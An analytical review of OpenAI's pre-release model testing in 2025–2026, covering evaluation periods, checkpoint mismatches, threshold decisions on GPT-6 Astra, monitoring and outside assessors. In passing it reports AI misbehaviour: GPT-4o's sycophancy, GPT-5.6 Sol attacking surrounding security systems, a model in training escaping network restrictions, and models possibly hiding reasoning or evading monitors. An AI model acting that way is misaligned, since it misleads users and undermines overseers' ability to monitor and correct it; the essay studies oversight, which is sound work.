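| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | gpt-5-thinking, with a first checkpoint four weeks before release | Needs considerable further work before the method will suit much more capable models |
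| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Did not verify OpenAI's assurances; could not fully compare scaffolds |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Did not test systematically for jailbreaks; refusals limited the analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Could not measure the time horizon robustly or check whether models are learning to evade monitoring |

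The testing periods didn't shorten steadily. METR had about a week with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, then two or three weeks with each of the next three releases in the table. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, but it was testing biology, so its period isn't directly comparable with METR's.

The early periods are also hard to compare with the later ones. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited experts to "qualitatively probe" and attack the models, work that automated tests don't make much faster, but it isn't clear how much of the seven months each expert spent testing. miclchen also warns that many companies don't publish testing periods and that a week of access doesn't necessarily mean a week of testing. The table supports the Financial Times' account that outside testing became much shorter, but it can't show how long OpenAI's own staff had to test.

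### Limits that more time would not remove

Lack of time clearly limited some of this work. According to TechCrunch, METR wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and that more elicitation would probably raise the model's scores. Apollo had a similar problem with another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint 12 days before the February 2026 launch and declined to give a formal assessment. The reason, quoted by miclchen, was that developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time.

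In other cases testers needed better access. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 protein-design tasks with possible harmful uses, but the model refused so often that its remaining answers were hard to interpret. OpenAI had turned off the filters around the model, but the model itself still tended to refuse. Another month with the same version might not have helped much, but a version trained not to refuse would have. METR's "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably trained this way.

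METR also depends on what OpenAI tells it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning, and whether OpenAI knew of tools that would make the model much more capable. OpenAI gave reassuring answers, which METR assumed were true. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), similar answers about GPT-5 had increased its confidence in its results. That confidence is reasonable if the answers are correct, but outsiders can't check them just by running the model for longer.

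By June 2026 METR had a more basic concern about testing before release. OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, which reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if later models seemed better behaved, METR would want to know whether they had improved or had learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish this, because testers would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

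### Testing one version and releasing another

Outside testers who begin before a model is finished may test a different version from the one the company releases. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and it also tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini. Before release, a company may train the model further, which can add dangerous abilities, or teach it to refuse more requests, which can make those abilities harder to see. The change between checkpoints can be large, as AISI found when a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did better on simulated attacks.

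The METR evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a short schedule makes this worse:

- On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November, it received another.
- On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
- On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

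METR collected its main results on the final model after the warning. It could do so only because its tests were automated, since nobody could repeat a study with human participants in a few days. But much of the slower work used to interpret those results still concerned the early checkpoint. METR had read through that checkpoint's failed runs to see whether the tasks were fair, and 11 of the 31 AI-research transcripts it searched for signs of sandbagging came from the same checkpoint.

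A company can reduce this problem by running the same automated tests on both versions, as OpenAI did with checkpoints and launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini. If the scores are close, the findings from slower tests of the checkpoint probably apply to the released model too. This works only for abilities that the automated tests cover, because any other ability could change without affecting the scores.

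A similar question arises when OpenAI sells one model in several forms. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with more parallel computation for each answer. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could materially affect the risks. Relying on the proxies is sensible for tests of factual knowledge, where extra computation may hardly change the results, but riskier for hacking, where AISI has found that larger computing budgets greatly increase success.

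### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has also released a model after people noticed a problem that its automated tests had missed. On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing version 2 of its framework, the company began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets before release, generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases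 measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and user trials overrule the testers' impressions.

The update changed how the model behaved, and the episode isn't evidence that OpenAI's tests missed a dangerous capability. OpenAI uses other tests to judge whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and we can't estimate from this episode how often those tests miss a dangerous model.

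The sycophancy case shows why a company needs time to investigate. More runs of the existing tests wouldn't have helped, because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI needed someone to find out why the model felt wrong to testers, which might have turned their vague unease into a specific finding that was harder to dismiss. The same could happen in a biology test if an expert thought a model's advice was unusually practical but its scores were below every threshold.

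The episode also shows that a small update can have a large effect, and OpenAI concluded from it that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

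OpenAI would be less likely to recover as quickly from releasing a model that gave people dangerous help. In this case, it could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. The problem was easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations. If a model gave dangerous help to a few people who wanted to keep it secret, the company might not find out for months, and withdrawing the model wouldn't undo the help they had already received.

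### Europe's standard of 20 working days

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers an outside standard for how long testing should take. In a passage that miclchen quotes, it describes "a period of at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The eight-week laboratory trial in biology would not have fitted into 20 business days.

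The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a legal category for the most advanced models. It allows a company to use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies which follow it comply with the EU's AI Act, which gives them a strong reason to sign.

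Most of the periods in the table are well below 20 working days. METR had about 5 for o1-preview and GPT-4.5, and about 10 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had about 6 for GPT-5.5. METR's three weeks of work on GPT-5 come to 15 working days, although it first had access 20 working days before the release. Only the red-teaming of GPT-4o, which had roughly 50 working days before launch, clearly exceeds the standard.

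Outside testers often had to finish in a quarter to a half of the time that is appropriate for most evaluations under the code. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the code, because several of these evaluations took place before the EU published it in July 2025. OpenAI's own staff may also have tested for much longer, as they ran automated tests on o3 throughout its training.

A separate standard, AEF-1, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems". A small improvement to a model that testers already know well should need less new work, but it is hard to know that an improvement is small before testing it.

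### Whether frequent quick tests are better than rare slow ones

OpenAI can argue that a short test of every release gives better protection than a long test of a few. Suppose a company releases a model every month, and each model's true score on some test is 3 points higher than the previous model's. A quick test of each release gives a score 10 points too low. A slow study measures the true score exactly, but the company has time for only one every six months. By the fifth release after a slow study, the newest model's true score is 15 points higher than that of the model studied, so the quick test is more accurate. If scores rise by only 1 point a month, the old study is never off by more than 5 points, and the slow study is better.

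The company can do better still by using both quick tests and slow studies, and using each slow study to set the margin it adds to later quick scores. It would have to keep repeating the slow studies, because the gap between quick scores and true ability can change.

METR used a sophisticated version of this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model's time horizon was about 2.7 hours, which was in line with the trend and only slightly above GPT-5's 2.3 hours. Extending the trend, METR estimated a time horizon of at most about 13 hours by April 2026. After allowing for other ways of making the projection, it judged that OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours and pose little risk of the kinds it was studying. Testers who can rely on such a trend can do as METR did and use evidence about earlier models, including how they performed in real use, instead of starting each investigation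 from nothing.

METR warns that it can't rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough. A smaller surprise came in April 2025, when o3 and o4-mini exceeded METR's projections from earlier models. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was too uncertain to confirm the projection. The trend has been useful, but it isn't reliable enough to be the only basis for clearing a model.

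The case for quick tests is much weaker if ability jumps between releases. A quick test may still detect the jump, but only days before the planned launch. With gradual growth, the company would have had months of warning from earlier models' scores, and people's experience with those models would have helped staff judge what a slightly higher score meant. After a jump, staff have to work out what the new score means and build any safeguards needed, and automation shortens these tasks least.

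Quick tests can also miss dangers that take a long time to find. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours of continuous work to discover that a model can help with a particular attack. If the company gives the expert 10 hours with each of 12 releases, and the expert has to start again each time, 120 hours of testing will never reveal a danger that one 40-hour study would. Experts can carry some of what they learn from one model to the next, so the real difference would be smaller, but they can't do this with a problem that appears only after long use of a single model. OpenAI admitted to a mistake of this kind in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the withdrawn update, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

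Slow studies don't have to delay every release. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a preview period, and it restricted internal use of Astra models before making them more widely available to staff. Limited access gives testers more time with the actual model while fewer people can misuse it. It offers less protection against a model that might do harm on its own, because even a small group of users can give it the tools and network access it needs.

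## What OpenAI's automated results decided, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI made four major decisions about whether a model had reached one of its capability thresholds. Each time, it had automated scores and some other evidence, but some doubt remained. The table shows how OpenAI resolved that doubt. GPT-6 Astra has two rows because OpenAI decided that case in two stages.

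| Decision | Automated scores | Other evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests and solved 59% of professional hacking challenges | Outside testing, including by METR and Apollo Research | Below High in every category |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (biology) | Did not prove that the model could help a novice make a known threat | Laboratory studies of novices, still unfinished | Treated as High, as a precaution |
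| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (cyber) | Above the thresholds on all three tests | Irregular found it most useful for narrow tasks and saw it fail every long, multi-stage attack | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 (cyber) | Significant gains in a few days of internal evaluations | Expert assessments | Critical not ruled out |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 (cyber) | Perfect score on known flaws, and far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on newer ones | Expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | Critical |

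OpenAI gave o3 and o4-mini the benefit of the doubt. In every later row, it assumed that the model might be dangerous.

### The decisions about High

The SAG found o3 below High in biology even though some of its published scores looked worrying. OpenAI also had results from outside testers, and its answers in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) name METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK AI safety institutes. The answers were collected by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. OpenAI called the outside testing "an additional layer of validation for key risks" and said testers had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. But METR had limited time and earlier checkpoints, so the outside testing had some of the same weaknesses as OpenAI's own tests.

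Three months later, OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate other software to complete a task. OpenAI treated it as High for biology despite having no proof that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Perhaps the new model was more worrying than o3, or perhaps OpenAI now had safeguards ready, which made it easier to be careful. The timing fits both explanations. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and that it set out plans that month for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. It applied the High label in July.

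The first High decision in cybersecurity followed a similar course. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A company that has already started building safeguards has less reason to dispute a high score. But OpenAI still judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below the High threshold later that month.

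Automated scores probably mattered most in the decision on GPT-5.3-Codex two months later. OpenAI acted on them even though it could have used Irregular's less impressive results as a reason to wait.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after internal evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments. This speed is an advantage of OpenAI's design, because a study like the eight-week biology laboratory trial could not have supported a warning within days. OpenAI also ran the evaluations almost four weeks before release, although its framework requires the automated suite only before deployment.

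OpenAI then paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and it monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires.

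Over the next 25 days, OpenAI gathered two kinds of further evidence, the first from more automated testing. Because Astra might have learned about the flaws in ExploitBench during training, OpenAI built the newer version of that test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the vulnerable software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

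The second kind was the expert-led work in which Astra broke into a browser and an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The newer benchmark gave the older one limited support by making it unlikely that leaked answers explained Astra's whole lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. But both tests were built from known flaws, and the definition of Critical is about unknown ones. Astra used two unreported flaws during the newer test, which was some evidence that it could exploit unknown flaws, although OpenAI hadn't designed the test to look for them. The experts' work addressed that ability directly, so it seems to have replaced the automated scores as the main evidence for the final decision.

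The scores clearly contributed to the first decision, but it is harder to say how much. OpenAI cited expert assessments on 7 August too, without explaining what the experts had found by then or whether the scores had prompted their work, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have made the same decision on the scores alone.

Even the final evidence left room for judgement. One way for a model to reach Critical is to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described Astra's ability in similar terms. But its published examples of expert-led attacks cover only one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it didn't publish. If not, it interpreted its own definition loosely, erring on the side of caution.

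The Astra case also provides little evidence about recall. Closer study supported the tests' one flag, which is mildly encouraging about precision, but to measure recall OpenAI would have to give the same scrutiny to models that its tests had cleared. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a natural choice, because OpenAI had judged it High rather than Critical. The September announcement compares the two models on benchmarks but reports no expert-led attempt by Sol on the same browser and operating system.

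Low scores played a larger part in OpenAI's other threshold decisions when it released Astra. In the same month that experts confirmed the danger in cybersecurity, the automated results helped OpenAI conclude that the model was below the Critical threshold in biology and the High threshold in AI self-improvement. If the tests understate what Astra can do, OpenAI is most likely to have made a mistake in those two areas.

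### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. The framework permits the release of a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The decision to release Astra therefore depended on whether its safeguards worked, and no longer on capability scores. OpenAI used automated tests for much of the safeguards assessment too.

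In one test, OpenAI reports, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying, so the refusal rate could not have justified the release by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers that check for misuse and limits on who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

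After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed another test that gave the model difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never did. The test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and zero failures are hard to interpret without the number of runs. Zero failures in 100 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the Astra system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

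OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over the reasoning it writes down. This weakens one of the protections OpenAI relied on for the release. OpenAI responds that the model's own good behaviour is the main defence and monitoring is a second layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

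### What the two sides would have predicted

According to OpenAI, a high automated score should lead to closer study or safeguards, even when that is inconvenient. Critics who think that testing serves the release schedule would expect OpenAI to act on high scores only when doing so is convenient, and to find reasons to dismiss the rest.

The decision on o3 fits the critics' view better. The published scores looked high, and OpenAI released the model as planned without explaining why the scores were reassuring. The two precautionary High decisions fit both views. OpenAI responded to the evidence cautiously, as its framework would lead one to expect, but it still released both models, and in both cases it had been preparing for the High label beforehand. OpenAI promises early preparation in its framework, but one would also see it if OpenAI waited to apply a label until it could do so without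 delaying a launch.

Astra is the better test because OpenAI announced the danger before its safeguards were ready, then paused some of its own work. This counts against the view that the company does whatever suits its schedule, though less strongly because OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. If it had stayed silent about Astra and the results had leaked, the damage to its reputation could have been severe.

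The rough numbers below estimate how far these cases can settle which account is right, starting from the assumption that the two are equally likely. Each percentage is a guess at how likely the events would be if that account were true, and the ratio is the first percentage divided by the second.

| What OpenAI did | If scores constrain its decisions | If they matter only when convenient | Ratio |
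|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared o3 | 30% | 80% | 0.375 |
| Treated ChatGPT agent as High | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Gave early warning about Astra and restricted work on it | 90% | 30% | 3 |

If the cases are independent, multiplying the ratios gives 1.42, which raises the probability that scores constrain OpenAI from 50% to about 59%. The first and last rows nearly cancel each other out, and the other two add little.

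The result depends heavily on o3. If OpenAI showed that o3 had been below every threshold it set in advance, the 30% might become 90%, and the final probability would rise to 81%. If o3 had been above most of them, the 30% might become 10%, and the final probability would fall to 32%. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a few numbers from April 2025.

### Which findings slowed OpenAI down

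If the critics are right, test results also shouldn't delay OpenAI much. OpenAI did slow down repeatedly in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than capability scores.

In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns. The article connects the pause to the Critical finding, because the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its September announcement it said it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. That incident came before the finding about Astra, so the pause can't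 be attributed to Astra's scores alone.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August while it raised security and safety standards. After a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

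Unlike the restrictions of 7 August, none of these measures clearly began with a finding about what a model could do. The capability tests did have some effect, since the finding about Astra made OpenAI extend its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. But they don't explain most of the caution OpenAI showed in the second half of 2026, when real incidents and doubts about containment seem to have delayed it more.

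A company can test more widely than its competitors and still leave outsiders unsure how the results affect its decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and variety of outside testers. Anthropic led the other five areas.

### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI published indicative thresholds for Astra's biology tests, but neither the August nor the September announcement gives a score that would have cleared the model of Critical cyber capability. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, ExploitBench, but 42.4% on another, ExploitGym. Without thresholds, a reader could cite the first score as a sign of extreme danger and the second as a sign that Astra was far from Critical capability.

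OpenAI also hasn't published a list of the models that passed the automated suite without a deep dive. Outside groups did test some cleared models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (tested by METR) and GPT-5.2-Codex (tested by Irregular). In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI writes that outside assessments help to validate its safety claims and "protect against blind spots". But a few assessments that OpenAI chose to arrange aren't enough to calculate how often the suite wrongly clears a model.

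The company's internal discussions are missing too. OpenAI's framework allows leadership to reject the SAG's recommendations, and a list of the ones it rejected would be some of the best evidence about whether test results constrain the company. If leadership had never rejected one, that would count against the critics, unless the SAG recommended only what it expected leadership to accept. Neither Astra announcement includes what the SAG recommended.

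### The framework's rewriting and the disputed team

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework behind all these decisions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the company as already rewriting the framework. Version 2 appears to have still been the latest public version at the end of November.

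The planned changes mostly concern safeguards. OpenAI wants to bring monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security together across training and release. This addresses a gap in version 2, which doesn't require safeguards for a model at High during development, even though the model could already do damage in a test. OpenAI also wants the framework to "better reflect the capabilities of future models", which might lead to new thresholds, but it hasn't described any new method for testing capabilities.

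OpenAI had already extended its monitoring by then. Automated detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. That is a substantial amount of computation to devote to safety, though it isn't meant to improve the company's capability tests.

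Version 2 also has a companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI writes that Version 2 can go beyond the law and, unlike the companion document, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Training compute therefore still affects some of OpenAI's legal duties, even though in 2025 the company stopped using it to trigger its own tests.

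The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If OpenAI moved the team's members elsewhere, the automated suite could keep running, but fewer people might have the time and standing to question a reassuring score. The reports don't settle which account is right, and a team can keep its name while losing staff or influence.

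### Safety cases and slower releases

In September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misbehaviour. The guidelines mainly cover alignment and containment, and don't require OpenAI to show that a low score on a biology or hacking test reflects a real lack of ability.

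By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Reviewing a model before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely partly answers Hobbhahn's objection that testing before release can come too late. The SAG's part in these reviews is less certain, because OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

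OpenAI also acknowledged that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". In April 2025, by contrast, it had presented automation as a way to keep up with faster releases. The added time goes mainly to gathering evidence of good behaviour and making sure that safeguards work, so the statement is not an admission that the capability tests had been too quick. A company could do both thoroughly and still spend only a few days measuring whether a model can help with a weapon.

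OpenAI's November proposal for shared industry limits includes perplexity as a measure of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the conditions for passing the first limit would still focus on how well developers can monitor their models.

### Four outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements that will give four organisations access to its internal systems for their work. The scopes below come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' own announcements.

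| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |
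| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

All four assessments concern alignment or monitoring. None will examine whether OpenAI's biology, hacking or self-improvement tests measure dangerous capabilities. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitors, but the two organisations haven't agreed on the scope.

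The terms give the assessors some independence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce is taking no payment and will send an unredacted report to the board committee that oversees safety. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to hide that it withheld something, though it can still withhold the evidence.

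Critics compared the programme with a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made in September to give outside evaluators "employee-level" access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

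Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of many of the research teams. Some screening is reasonable when outsiders will see valuable secrets, and Transluce says OpenAI may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It would be more troubling if OpenAI used this power to exclude its critics, but Mother Jones gives no example of this.

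Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check could be fairly simple for the Preparedness Framework. An assessor would need to see the thresholds OpenAI set in advance, the scores, the SAG's recommendations and what leadership decided.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and cover alignment tests, with information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. OpenAI hasn't announced an equivalent assessment for its capability tests.
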